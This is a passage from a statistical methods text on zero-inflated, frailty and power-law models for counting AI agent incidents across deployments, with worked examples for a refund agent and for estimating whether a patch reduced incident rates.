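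The third explanation is clustering. If there were only 20 separate causes, each affecting one deployment at random and producing two or three incidents there, the expected number of incident-free deployments would be 1,000e^(−0.02), which is also about 980. All the deployments could then be equally prone to incidents. An operator can check for clustering from the dates and causes of the repeat incidents, but not from the counts.

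If the repeats are separate incidents, their distribution helps distinguish the first two models. The table shows how many deployments each model predicts.

| Incidents in the deployment | Zero-inflated Poisson | Gamma frailty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 980 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 or more | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With an immune group, the affected deployments are all alike and most have one to three incidents. With a gamma frailty, about half of the affected deployments have a single incident and a few have very many. Suppose five deployments have one incident, six have two, five have three, three have four and one has six. The AIC is then about 10 points lower for the zero-inflated model than for the frailty model. If instead ten have one, four have two, two have three, and the last four have 4, 5, 7 and 10, the AIC is about 15 points lower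 for the frailty model. Both records have 980 deployments without incidents and 50 incidents in total, so only the repeats distinguish them. Real records are often less clear, because the number of deployments with exactly one incident varies by about two in either direction by chance, and seven or eight would fit either model fairly well.

The number of deployments with exactly one incident is useful even to an operator who can't choose between the models. A deployment with expected count μ has exactly one incident with probability μe^(−μ). It has none with probability e^(−μ), and its expected count in the next window of the same length is still μ if nothing changes. The product of these two is also μe^(−μ), so the number of deployments with one incident estimates how many incidents the currently incident-free deployments will have in the next window. If five deployments had one incident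 each, the operator should expect about five incidents among the 980 incident-free ones. This works for any mixture of rates, but not if the incidents come in clusters.

### Tests for excess zeros

The usual score test for zero inflation, which van den Broek published in 1995, needs only the fitted Poisson model. With n incidents in m equally exposed deployments, of which z have none, and with p = e^(−n/m), the statistic is

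S = (z − mp)² / [mp(1 − p) − np²]

If there is no inflation, S has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. The refund agent's S is 87. S includes the term np² because the analyst estimated p from the same incidents, and the term has a large effect when incidents are rare. It reduces the standard deviation of the refund agent's zeros from 4.4 accounts to about 1. With a standard deviation of 4.4, ten extra zeros would be only moderately surprising.

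The chi-squared approximation is rough when chance would produce only one or two repeat incidents. A simulation is safer and hardly more work. The analyst randomly assigns the observed number of incidents to deployments, with probability proportional to each deployment's exposure, counts the deployments with no incidents, and does this several thousand times.

Neither method shows that any deployment is immune. S depends only on the number of zeros and the total, so it can't be used to tell whether the repeats come from an immune group, frailty or clusters. A large S is evidence only against the assumption that incidents occur independently and at a common rate.

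The likelihood ratio test has the same boundary problem for π as for φ, and halving the p-value is right only if the statistic is zero in half of all samples. *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models* (Wilson, 2015) reports early simulations in which that share depended on the number of explanatory variables. The share also depends on how rare incidents are. In the fleet with 50 incidents in 1,000 deployments, the estimate of π is zero when there are fewer than two repeats, so the statistic is zero about two-thirds of the time.

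Wilson mainly criticizes the use of a test that Vuong introduced in 1989 for comparing two models when neither is a special case of the other. If the two fit equally well, the test's statistic is normally distributed with mean zero. Many researchers use the test to compare a zero-inflated model with the ordinary version, and *Vuong's non-nested hypothesis test*, a help page in the widely used R package pscl, gives this as an example. But the ordinary Poisson model is a special case of the zero-inflated one, with π = 0. Wilson simulated 100,000 Poisson samples of 100 observations each and found that the statistic was practically never negative, whereas under the normal distribution it would be negative half the time. Wilson shows that the problem remains when software estimates π on a logistic scale, as it usually does. On that scale π can approach zero but never reach it, which some authors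 take to mean that the models are separate.

*Testing for zero inflation in count models* (Desmarais and Harden, 2013) proposed corrections for the extra parameters. Wilson replies that these subtract a constant, which shifts the distribution without making it normal. Wilson would prefer tests based on models in which π can be negative, so that zero is not at the boundary. A negative π means fewer zeros than expected, which does happen. *A comparative analysis of several multivariate zero-inflated and zero-modified models* (Zhang, Pitt and Wu, 2022) describes insurance data in which incomplete records left out some policyholders without claims. An AI company that builds its list of deployments from its complaints file would likewise leave out deployments without complaints.

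Testing first and then choosing a model causes another difficulty. Campbell (2019), in *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion*, simulated counts that had no relationship with an explanatory variable, used preliminary tests or AIC to pick a model, and recorded how often that model showed a significant relationship anyway. With 250 Poisson observations averaging about 1.6, the false positive rate was 4.9 per cent after the tests and 6.1 per cent after choosing by AIC, against a target of 5. In small samples the excess could be substantial. (Campbell's procedure uses Vuong's test for zero inflation, because it seemed to be the most common in practice.)

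If the explanatory variable is whether a patch is in place, reporting a significant relationship amounts to claiming that the patch changed the incident rate. Campbell describes a "catch-22" with small samples, since they have too little power to reveal a wrong model, and their results are also harmed most when the analyst picks a new model after looking at the data. An operator with few incidents would do better to specify the model before releasing the patch and to also report the result under the main alternative.

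### The dispute over safe roads

Researchers who study road crashes have debated for two decades whether excess zeros are evidence of a safe group. *Modeling accident frequencies as zero-altered probability processes* (1997) argued early on for using the zero-inflated Poisson model to separate road sections that are truly safe from those that merely had no accidents during the study. It listed the power of Vuong's test among the method's advantages.

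Lord, Washington and Ivan (2005), in *Poisson, Poisson-gamma and zero-inflated regression models of motor vehicle crashes*, objected to this account of how crashes happen. Each vehicle on a road has a small chance of crashing, which varies between vehicles, and the crash count is the total across all of them. The chance of a crash on a road with traffic is therefore small but never zero. Their simulation produced "excess" zeros without any safe group when traffic was light or when each count covered a very short stretch of road or time. They recommended choosing larger units of road or time, adding better explanatory variables and allowing for unexplained differences between sites.

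The objection is convincing about the mechanism, but its point about short windows needs a qualification. Halving the window produces more zeros, but a Poisson model with the right rate for each site predicts them. There are excess zeros only if the model leaves out differences between sites or periods. Longer windows also have a drawback. Chen, Chen and Ma point out that crash models with long time units lose information about changing weather and traffic, and they use zero-inflated models with finer units. The problem is greater for an AI operator, because a window long enough to remove most of the zeros may well extend across the date of the patch.

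Defenders of the zero-inflated model mostly cite how well it fits. *Modeling road traffic crashes with zero-inflation and site-specific random effects* combined a zero-inflated model with a separate random effect for each site, and found that this could improve both fit and prediction for crashes in Singapore from 1998 to 2005. But a better fit doesn't identify the mechanism, as the 980 zeros in the invented fleet show. Nor does the fit always improve. *Modeling young driver motor vehicle crashes* found that zero-inflated Poisson and negative binomial models gave comparable results.

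Malyshkina and Mannering (2008) offer a more interesting reply in *Zero-state Markov switching count-data models*. They accept that no road section can be perfectly safe for ever, and treat their zero state as an approximation to a "nearly safe" state in which accidents are extremely rare. A section can enter or leave this state from year to year. They fitted the model to 5,769 accidents on 335 sections of Indiana interstate highway between 1995 and 1999. Its log marginal likelihood, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, was 336 and 263 higher than those of two standard zero-inflated models.

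These improvements are very large, but both competing models also had a zero state, so the comparison doesn't show that one is needed. The switching model gives each section its own probabilities of changing state, while the standard models account for differences between sections only through recorded features such as length and curvature. Part of the gain may therefore come from lasting differences between sections, which a frailty would also capture. Once "safe" means "nearly safe", the two sides disagree more about which approximation to use than about roads. Lord later led a project whose brief, Safe-D's *Analyzing Highway Safety Datasets* (2020), recommends the negative binomial-Lindley model for data with many zeros. That model also allows for very uneven risk without a perfectly safe group.

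The inference that Lord and colleagues criticised is still common. In *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events*, Zhang, Guillen and colleagues (2025) studied 354 commercial drivers in Ireland whose vehicles automatically recorded events such as harsh braking and lane departures. They attribute the many zeros to one-week windows and unequal driving, but adopt zero-inflated models because an ordinary Poisson model predicts too few zeros. This is reasonable for predicting next week's events for an insurer, but it isn't evidence that some of the drivers can't have a near miss.

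### Immunity in AI fleets

The case for structural zeros is strongest when something specific makes the event impossible. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, gives the example of counting the children born to each woman in a sample of 50-year-olds, some of whom are biologically sterile. *Modeling crashes involving pedestrians and motorized traffic* (Shankar, Ulfarsson and colleagues, 2003) applies zero-inflated models to pedestrian crashes. These are a better candidate than crashes in general, because a pedestrian crash can't happen on a road where nobody walks.

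Software can rule out an incident more completely than a road can rule out a crash. But the analyst can usually tell from the operator's logs which accounts had the refund tool switched off or never received a refund request. Those accounts have no relevant exposure, so the analyst can exclude them and does not need to estimate π.

An unknown immune group is much less plausible among copies of the same model that do similar work. The copies share faults, so a kind of request that makes one fail can make the others fail too. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Accounts differ mostly in how often such requests arrive, which is a difference in rate. If the refund agent goes wrong only on orders in a foreign currency, an account with no foreign customers is immune until the first one places an order. Malyshkina and Mannering's switching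 model is closer to this situation than a fixed π is, though a log of foreign orders would be better than either.

An operator can also use logs to check whether an estimate of π is plausible. The zero-inflated Poisson model applied to the refund agent gives a π of 0.92, so only about 16 of the 200 accounts could have had an incident. Suppose the permission log shows that 80 accounts had the tool switched on and handled similar numbers of refund requests. The model could then be right only if something unknown protected about 64 of them. The incidents are still concentrated when only these 80 accounts are counted. If the 23 incidents had fallen at random among them, about 60 accounts would have had none and there would have been about three repeats, but 68 had none and there were 11 repeats. The switched-off accounts therefore explain little of the pattern. The next things to check are whether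 some accounts have unusually difficult customers and whether runs of incidents share a single cause.

Some accounts with no recorded incidents may have had incidents that nobody reported. Zhang, Pitt and Wu note that drivers may not claim for minor damage because they want to keep a no-claims discount. Similarly, a shop that finds it easier to absorb a small wrongful refund than to complain will look immune in the company's records, and no model of the counts can distinguish it from a shop that is immune. The company can check for unreported incidents by auditing conversations from a random sample of the accounts with none recorded. If it audits 50 accounts and finds no missed incidents, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of all such accounts have incidents that this kind of audit would detect.

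## Fitting a power law with a group of incident-free deployments

If an operator can't tell from its logs whether some accounts are immune, it can add an immune group to the power law and estimate the group's size. Adding the group often doesn't change the estimate of β at all, so the conclusion about whether the fleet is improving stays the same, but it can greatly change the forecast for a particular account.

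### The model in full

Call a deployment susceptible if it can have incidents. A share π of deployments are structural zeros, and the rest follow a common power law. Deployment j is under observation from Sⱼ to Tⱼ, so its expected count if susceptible is μⱼ = λ(Tⱼ^β − Sⱼ^β). If it has no incidents, it contributes

π + (1 − π)e^(−μⱼ)

to the likelihood. If it has incidents at times tᵢⱼ, it must be susceptible, and it contributes

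(1 − π) × [Π λβtᵢⱼ^(β−1)] × e^(−μⱼ)

The fleet's likelihood is the product of these terms over all deployments. The model treats immunity as permanent, so it doesn't describe an account whose refund tool is on in March and off in April.

The incident times are essential. *Integrated Quality Inspection and Production Run Optimization for Imperfect Production Systems* (2025), a manufacturing paper in *Mathematics*, uses a likelihood that includes only the number of events in each system. If all windows have the same length T, the distribution of these counts depends on λ and β only through the expected count λT^β, which is the same for infinitely many pairs of λ and β. Counts alone can therefore be used to estimate β only if the windows differ.

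The evidence from a single incident-free deployment depends on how many incidents it should have had. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is susceptible is

sⱼ = (1 − π)e^(−μⱼ) / [π + (1 − π)e^(−μⱼ)]

With π = 0.5, a deployment with no incidents and μ = 0.1 still has a 0.475 probability of being susceptible, barely below the initial 0.5. With μ = 3, the probability is 0.047. It falls to 5 per cent when the expected count μ reaches about 2.9. The refund agent averaged 0.115 incidents per account over two months, and at that rate an account would need more than four years without an incident to reach 5 per cent.

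### The fitting algorithm

If the analyst knew which deployments were susceptible, they could leave out the structural zeros and the fit would be simple. Without that knowledge, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates the probability that each deployment is susceptible and improves these estimates in rounds.

The analyst chooses starting values, usually λ and β from the ordinary fit and some π above zero. (From a π of exactly zero, the algorithm never moves.) In the expectation step, each incident-free deployment gets the weight sⱼ from the formula above, and each deployment with incidents gets a weight of 1. The maximisation step then re-estimates the parameters from all m deployments and their n incidents:

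π = 1 − Σ sⱼ / m

λ = n / Σ sⱼ(Tⱼ^β − Sⱼ^β)

n/β + ΣΣ ln tᵢⱼ = λ Σ sⱼ(Tⱼ^β ln Tⱼ − Sⱼ^β ln Sⱼ)

The last two are the fleet equations from the pooled analysis, with each deployment's exposure multiplied by its weight. A computer solves them together. The new values give new weights, and the two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak, so the analyst should try several starting values.

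Suppose the invoice company has 20 agents that all started at launch and did equal amounts of work. Its ten incidents occurred in five of them, with counts of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. The table starts from a π of 0.5 and an expected count of 1 per susceptible agent.

| Round | Weight of an incident-free agent | π | Expected count if susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
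| 2 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Final | 0.085 | 0.69 | 1.59 |

At the end, the 15 incident-free agents count as 1.3 susceptible ones, which makes 6.3 in total. It is easy to leave these 1.3 out of the sum for λ when writing the code, which here would raise the expected count from 1.59 to 2. The manufacturing paper's description of its code contains this mistake, although the estimates it reports look right.

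### Adding frailty and covariates

The mixed version adds a gamma frailty with variance φ to the susceptible deployments. A deployment without incidents then contributes

π + (1 − π)(1 + φμⱼ)^(−1/φ)

and one with incidents contributes (1 − π) times the frailty likelihood Lⱼ from the pooled analysis. In the EM algorithm, the weight of a deployment becomes the probability that it is susceptible, multiplied by its estimated frailty, calculated as before. The analyst finds φ numerically in each round.

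A model can use two or three fixed levels of risk instead of the gamma distribution. *Estimating the Ratio of Means in a Zero-inflated Poisson Mixture Model* (2022) uses an immune group and two Poisson groups with different rates. It allows unequal exposures and also uses EM. Its model could describe a fleet in which some customers send ordinary requests and others send unusually difficult ones, but it is a model of counts and has no β.

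Recorded characteristics can affect either part of the model. A logistic regression for the immune share is

ln[πⱼ/(1 − πⱼ)] = a₀ + a₁zⱼ

where zⱼ might be 1 if the customer bought the refund tool. For the rate, the analyst multiplies μⱼ by e^(gxⱼ), where xⱼ might be the share of orders in a foreign currency. It is risky to put the same characteristic in both parts. If banks have few incidents, either more banks are immune or the susceptible ones have a lower rate, and only repeat incidents can separate the two. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *The Analysis of Criminal Recidivism*, had only one characteristic, sex, and tried it in each part separately for this reason.

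### Why β stays the same

Suppose that all deployments have the same window, from 0 to T, and write μ for λT^β. The intensity at an incident time can then be rewritten as

λβt^(β−1) = μ × (β/t)(t/T)^β

If z of the m deployments have no incidents, the whole likelihood becomes

[π + (1 − π)e^(−μ)]^z × [(1 − π)e^(−μ)]^(m−z) × μⁿ × Π (β/tᵢⱼ)(tᵢⱼ/T)^β

Everything before the last product contains only π and μ, and the last product contains only β. The best value of β is therefore the same for every value of π and μ:

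β̂ = n / ΣΣ ln(T/tᵢⱼ)

This is the ordinary estimate of β. The number of incidents in a deployment depends on whether it is susceptible and on its incident rate, but their timing within the window depends only on β. A deployment without incidents has no incident times, so it provides no information about β, whether or not it is susceptible.

Frailty doesn't affect the last product either. A deployment's multiplier u changes its contribution to the likelihood by a factor of u^nⱼ e^(−(u−1)μ), which doesn't contain β, so β̂ was the same with and without gamma frailty in the pooled analysis. Asfaw and Lindqvist (2014), in *Unobserved heterogeneity in the power law nonhomogeneous Poisson process*, noted that the result fails when windows differ. Almeida, Paixão and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple repairable systems under dependent competing risks with nonparametric Frailty*, obtained the same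 split for multipliers with any distribution, so it also covers structural zeros, which are deployments whose multiplier is zero.

For the 20 invoice agents, all three models give the same estimate of β. The zero-inflated and frailty models fit the counts better than the plain one, by 3.5 and 3.1 units of log-likelihood respectively.

| Model | π | φ | Average expected count of susceptible agents | β̂ (95 per cent interval) |
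|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.544 (0.26 to 0.93) |
| Zero-inflated | 0.69 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.544 (0.26 to 0.93) |
| Gamma frailty | 0 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.544 (0.26 to 0.93) |

The interval and the p-value for a trend stay the same because the chi-squared calculations behind them take the number of incidents as given and use only their times.

Almeida and colleagues also analysed real warranty records. Of 439 cars observed for their first 3,000 miles, 267 had no failures and the other 172 had 274 in total. If the cars were alike, about 235 should have had none, so there are clearly too many zeros. A zero-inflated Poisson model would account for the extra zeros only if 39 per cent of the cars were immune to failure, which is hard to believe. A gamma frailty with a variance of about 0.9 gives the same number of zeros with no immune cars. An analyst who only wants the trend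 doesn't have to choose between these models. Almeida and colleagues calculated β as 0.30, 0.41 and 0.70 for the three causes of failure in the records without using the frailties. Their warning that ignoring such differences between cars can lead to underestimated parameters therefore doesn't apply to β in their data.

The deployments need not be the same size. If one account always handles ten times as many refund requests as another, its expected incident count is ten times as high, but its incidents are spread over the window in the same way. The incident times therefore determine the shape of the curve separately from π, as long as each account's share of the fleet's use stays constant. This also holds for curves other than the power law, such as one where the intensity levels off at a floor. None of these models corrects for clustered incidents, which still make the interval for β too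 narrow.

### When windows or groups differ

With unequal windows, μⱼ depends on β differently for each deployment, so the likelihood no longer splits. Under the zero-inflated model, an incident-free deployment gets a weight close to zero if it has been running for years, but near 1 − π if it started last week. This shifts the exposure in the equation for β towards newer deployments, which changes β̂.

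The plain estimate of β is still right on average in a large fleet if accounts join and leave for reasons unrelated to their risk and π is the same among early and late customers. However, its standard error is usually too small because the plain model ignores differences between accounts.

The plain estimate goes wrong when the mix of accounts changes. Suppose 50 accounts join at launch and all use the refund tool. Another 200 join halfway through the study, but only 50 of them use the tool. Every account with the tool has the same constant intensity of two incidents per full length of the study, so the true β is 1. For simplicity, t is time since launch and each account's use is steady. If incidents occur in exactly the expected numbers, the three fitting methods give these results.

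| Model | β̂ |
|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.69 |
| Zero-inflated, one π for all accounts | 0.85 |
| Zero-inflated, separate π for launch and later accounts | 1.00 |

Under the plain model, the arrival of immune customers looks like reliability growth. Using a single π removes only about half of this error, because it overestimates the immune share among launch accounts and underestimates it among later ones. Fitting the third model requires the accounts' joining dates but not a list of which accounts use the tool.

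Early exits can have the same effect. Suppose half the accounts are immune, the others have a constant intensity of two incidents per window, and every customer cancels after a first incident. By the end of the window, 88 per cent of the remaining accounts are immune. In a large fleet, the plain model gives a β̂ of about 0.76 even though no account has become safer, while the zero-inflated model gives 1. But this correction depends heavily on the assumed intensity curve. Each account has at most one incident, so the only evidence for an immune group is the exact way first incidents become rarer, and a slightly different curve could produce almost the same pattern.

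β itself may also differ between groups. If the groups are known, the analyst can fit each separately, and within a group that shares one window, π again has no effect on β̂. If they are unknown, an account's incident times become evidence about which group it belongs to, so the analyst has to estimate the groups and their trends together. A patch that reaches accounts on different dates causes a similar problem, because the accounts no longer share one intensity curve.

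### Forecasts for individual deployments

Even when β̂ stays the same, the models make different predictions about which deployments will have the next incidents. For the fleet of 1,000 deployments in which 50 incidents fell on 20 deployments, the table gives the expected number of incidents in the next window of the same length, assuming that the intensity stays constant.

| Record so far | Plain | Zero-inflated | Gamma frailty |
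|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.010 |
| One incident | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Six incidents | 0.05 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

All three models forecast 50 incidents for the whole fleet, so an operator can use the plain model to decide how many complaints staff to hire, but not to decide which accounts to audit. If β is not 1, every figure in the table is multiplied by 2^β − 1, which is 0.46 for a β of 0.544.

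The zero-inflated model makes the same forecast for every affected account, whether it has had one incident or six. The frailty model forecasts six times as many incidents for an account with six as for an account with one. An operator who can audit only five accounts can use the frailty model to pick those with the most incidents, but the zero-inflated model gives no basis for choosing among the 20.

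A forecast for new customers needs more caution than one for the existing fleet. In simulations by Almeida and colleagues, the error in the average expected count hardly grew as the differences between systems increased, because their model requires the multipliers in the sample to average exactly 1 and the simulated data seem to follow the same rule. Their interval therefore describes the systems already in the sample. In one simulation of ten systems, with an average expected count of 5 and a multiplier variance of 5, the typical error was 0.7. It would have been about 3.6 if the systems had been a random draw from a larger population.

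### When the data can't determine π

Estimating π requires repeat incidents or large differences in exposure. Suppose 50 incidents fall on 50 different deployments out of 1,000 with equal exposure. If all the deployments are susceptible, chance should produce about 1.2 repeats. If only half are susceptible, their incident rate must be twice as high to produce the same total, and chance should produce about 2.4 repeats. Since no deployment had a repeat, the likelihood is highest when π is zero.

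This estimate doesn't show that every deployment is at risk. Half the fleet could well be immune, since the record is less than four times as probable with π = 0 as with π = 0.5. The data count against a very large immune group, since the record is more than 200 times as probable with π = 0 as with π = 0.8.

If exposure is unequal, π can be above zero even without repeats. This would happen if most of the busiest accounts had no incidents while several quiet ones had one each. This conclusion assumes that a susceptible account's expected count is proportional to its use, but busy accounts might have fewer incidents per request because their staff check the agent's work more carefully.

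When some deployments have repeat incidents, immunity and frailty together can also explain the zeros. Each row below gives an average of exactly 50 incidents and 980 incident-free deployments in a fleet of 1,000.

| π | Average expected count of susceptible deployments | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 6.5 |
| 0.978 | 2.23 | 0 |

The share at risk ranges from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Only the distribution of repeats among the 20 affected deployments can distinguish between these rows, and 20 deployments are few for estimating both π and φ. An operator who reports the share at risk should therefore give its value under several models. Estimates of φ are also too low on average, even with much more data. In simulations by Asfaw and Lindqvist with about 63 failures per system, the estimates averaged 0.93 when the true value was 1. The refund agent had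 only about one incident for every nine accounts.

Asfaw explained why incidents that cause further incidents can look like frailty. Gamma frailty is equivalent to a model in which a system's intensity rises with each failure. In corrected form, if w(t) is the common intensity and W(t) the expected count to date, the intensity of a system that has already had N failures is

w(t)(1 + φN) / (1 + φW(t))

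Each new incident suggests that the account has a high multiplier, so its estimated risk goes up even if the account itself hasn't changed. Under zero inflation, the estimated risk jumps at the first incident, which proves that the account is susceptible, and later incidents don't raise it further. To check whether the account became riskier, the operator can look for causes such as a reused memory entry.

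Étienne, Parent and colleagues explain extra zeros without an immune group in *Random effects compound Poisson model to represent data with extra zeros* (2009). They modelled catches of marine invertebrates in trawl surveys, where the animals come in patches and many hauls catch none. In a compound Poisson model, the patches follow a Poisson process and each contains a random amount. Étienne and colleagues object that standard zero-inflated models don't behave consistently when the scale of observation changes.

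The objection applies to an operator who fits a zero-inflated model to weekly counts and redraws each account's immunity every week. With π = 0.5 and μ = 1, the probability of no incidents is 0.68 for one week and therefore 0.47 for two. But a zero-inflated model fitted to fortnights, with π = 0.5 and μ = 2, gives 0.57. Making immunity permanent avoids this inconsistency. The compound model, with one cause in place of each patch, better describes an agent whose wrongful refunds come in runs.

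Bayesian methods always produce an estimate of π, but when data are sparse it may come mostly from the prior. For the fleet with 50 incidents and no repeats, a uniform prior, which treats all values of π as equally likely, gives a posterior mean of about 0.24. A prior that expects 80 per cent of deployments to be immune, with about as much weight as ten deployments of known status, gives about 0.6. The maximum-likelihood estimate from the same data is zero. If all deployments share one observation window and the priors for π and β are independent, the choice of prior for π doesn't affect the estimate of β.

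### Published applications

The manufacturing paper uses the zero-inflated power law to decide how long a toy factory should run its production line and how many items it should inspect. Here an event is a shift of the line into a state with more defects. The paper sets β = 2, so the risk rises during a run, with a scale of 5.3 months (the time by which a susceptible line has one expected shift) and π = 0.3. From 500 simulated records, the EM algorithm estimated these values as 2.017, 5.328 and 0.305. The algorithm can therefore work when the model is true and the data are plentiful, but the simulation isn't evidence that any factory has immune production lines. The paper describes its parameters as based on company records but publishes no fit to those records.

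*Integrated Quality Inspection and Production Run Optimization for Imperfect Production Systems* also treats a π of 0.3 as a 30 per cent chance of a defect-free run, but that figure covers only the immune cases. The formula gives the recommended run of 1.5 months a 95 per cent chance of having no shift, mostly because the run is short. Records of runs that short would contain little information about π.

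Silva and colleagues applied the model to real data, police records of aggravated assault in Belo Horizonte and four neighbouring Brazilian cities from 2013 to 2019. Of 23,700 people recorded as offenders or suspects, 93.3 per cent had no second recorded assault. The model puts the share who would never reoffend at about 91 per cent, so by this estimate only about one in 45 of those without a second assault was susceptible and merely hadn't reoffended yet. (In the paper's formulas π is the share who can reoffend, but its results use π for the share who can't, so anyone using the accompanying software should check which one it reports.)

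The plain power law had a β of 0.96 and the zero-inflated one 1.09, but the two fits don't seem to describe the same events, so the difference is weak evidence that ignoring immunity can make a rising rate look like a falling one. If time is in days, the plain model's estimates imply about one assault per person over the seven years, which is close to the recorded average of 1.12 including the first assault. The zero-inflated estimates imply about 0.13 per person, which fits repeat assaults only. With the same events and one common window, the two models would have had practically identical values of β. The paper's comparison of fit has the same problem. Its criterion, where lower is better, falls from 488,816 to 62,164 with zero inflation, but much of that drop probably comes from having far fewer events to predict.

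The comparisons among the zero-inflated models are more reliable. The fit was better when sex affected the chance of being immune (62,092) than when it affected the rate (62,158). Silva and colleagues conclude that men were 1.48 times as likely as women to be able to reoffend, but their coefficients give a ratio of about 1.8. The best model (62,075) replaced the power law with a flexible curve that fell, rose and fell again, so the rate did not rise steadily, as it would under a power law with a β of 1.09.

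Their simulations recovered β with almost no bias, and the intervals for π contained the true value about 90 to 95 per cent of the time in the published scenarios. But even the sparsest scenario averaged 6.3 events per person, about 50 times as many as in the police data. The police data still included roughly 1,600 repeat offenders, enough for the uniform prior on π to matter little. An AI operator with a dozen affected accounts has neither the simulations' high event counts per person nor the police data's large number of repeat offenders.

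As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a zero-inflated power law for AI incidents. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) suggested using Poisson models of reliability growth for AI algorithms. It also described a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds a process with a constant rate to one with a falling rate, since an AI system in a changing environment may never become fully reliable. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the Crow-AMSAA model to estimate how many test miles an autonomous vehicle would need to reach a target failure rate, apparently without an immune group. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues still listed models of dispersion and clustering in agent and fleet incidents as a direction for research.

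A first attempt at fitting this model could use California's disengagement files. The vehicles in those files joined and left at different times, so allowing for zero inflation could change the estimate of β.

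## Estimating the effect of a patch

A β below 1 doesn't show that any particular patch worked, because the power law describes steady improvement over many fixes, while one patch changes the rate on one date.

Suppose the invoice company released a new check on supplier names after 500 thousand task-hours, halfway through its record. Seven of the ten incidents occurred before the release and three after it. The fitted power law, with a β of 0.544, assumes no sudden change at that point and puts 6.9 of the ten incidents in the first half, so the decline already under way accounts for the whole difference.

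The Department of Defense reserves the model for tests in which engineers make fixes as they go, and warns that the model does not account for improvements from fixes they delay until the end of the test.

An operator can have good evidence that its patching works overall without being able to assess any single patch. If it releases a patch at the end of every month and each one cuts the incident rate by 10 per cent, detecting the effect of one patch takes about 2,200 incidents under the assumptions of the power calculation below. Over a year, though, the rate in the second half is 47 per cent lower than in the first, and detecting that drop takes about 60 incidents.

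### Trend, step or both

The rate ratio ρ is the incident rate after a patch divided by the rate before it. An analyst can describe the intensity around a patch in three ways.

- Smooth power law: λβt^(β−1) throughout
- Two rates: a constant rate before the patch and ρ times that rate after it
- Trend plus step: λβt^(β−1) before the patch and ρλβt^(β−1) after it

The table shows their results for the invoice agents, patched at 500, and for the abrupt record used earlier to check the power law's fit. That record had an incident every 40 thousand task-hours until a fix at 400, then only one more, at 700. "Fit" is the gain in log-likelihood over a constant-rate model.

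| Model | Invoice agents: ρ | Fit | Abrupt record: ρ | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth power law | – | 2.30 | – | 1.50 |
| Two rates | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 5.51 |
| Trend plus step | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.06 | 5.58 |

For the invoice agents, the estimated cut in the incident rate after the patch is 57 per cent under the two-rate model, but only 9 per cent once the model includes a trend. With the trend included, the step improves the fit by only 0.01. The approximate 95 per cent interval for ρ runs from 0.18 to 4.6, so the patch could have removed most of the incidents or more than quadrupled their rate.

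The abrupt record is much more informative. Adding a step to the trend raises the log-likelihood by about 4.1, and a gain at least that large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the fix had done nothing. This calculation assumes the company knew the date of the fix from its release log. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the one that fits best will find an apparent step in many records that have none.

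A gradual downward trend and a sudden drop at the patch are hard to tell apart because both put more incidents before the patch than after it. They differ only in the pattern within each period. Under a trend, incidents also become rarer between launch and the patch, but that decline is hard to estimate from a handful of incidents. If a patch halfway through the record halves an otherwise constant rate, an analyst needs about 90 incidents to detect the change when allowing for a trend, compared with 54 when a trend can be ruled out.

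### Comparing two rates exactly

If the rate was steady apart from the patch, there is an exact test of whether it changed. Let n₁ incidents occur in exposure E₁ before the patch and n₂ in exposure E₂ after it, with n in total. Under the Poisson model, each of the n incidents independently falls after the patch with probability

q = ρE₂ / (E₁ + ρE₂)

so n₂ has a binomial distribution. If the patch had no effect, ρ is 1 and q is simply the share of exposure after the patch. The one-sided p-value is the probability of n₂ or fewer successes in n trials at that q. The unknown incident rate has dropped out of the calculation.

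The refund agent had 14 incidents in the month before its patch and 9 in the month after, with equal use. If the patch had no effect, each of the 23 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either month, and nine or fewer would fall after the patch 20 per cent of the time. The earlier figure of one in nine was lower because it treated the old rate as known. An exact interval for q converts to an interval for ρ through ρ = qE₁ / [(1 − q)E₂]. The estimate of ρ is 0.64, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 1.6.

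The 188 incident-free accounts don't affect this result. If every account received the patch on the same day and had the same ratio of use before the patch to use after it, each account's incidents split between the two periods with the same q, whatever the account's own rate, and structural zeros have no incidents to split. Zero inflation and stable frailty therefore don't change ρ̂ or its p-value, for the same reason that they didn't change β̂ in fleets with one common window. This also holds when the model includes a trend.

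Incidents that share a cause should count as one event, so if the 23 incidents had only 12 separate causes, the test should count 12. Variation between months makes the estimate less precise, and the test can't detect this variation from two totals. Waymo's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as a Poisson model allows. With that much variation, an operator would need roughly twice as many incidents for the same precision, spread over enough months for good and bad ones to average out.

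### How many incidents a comparison needs

The table gives the total number of incidents, before and after the patch combined, needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. It assumes equal exposure in both periods and uses the normal approximation. The exact test needs a few more incidents because counts are whole numbers.

| True rate ratio | Incidents needed |
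|---|---|
| 0.8 | 499 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 19 |

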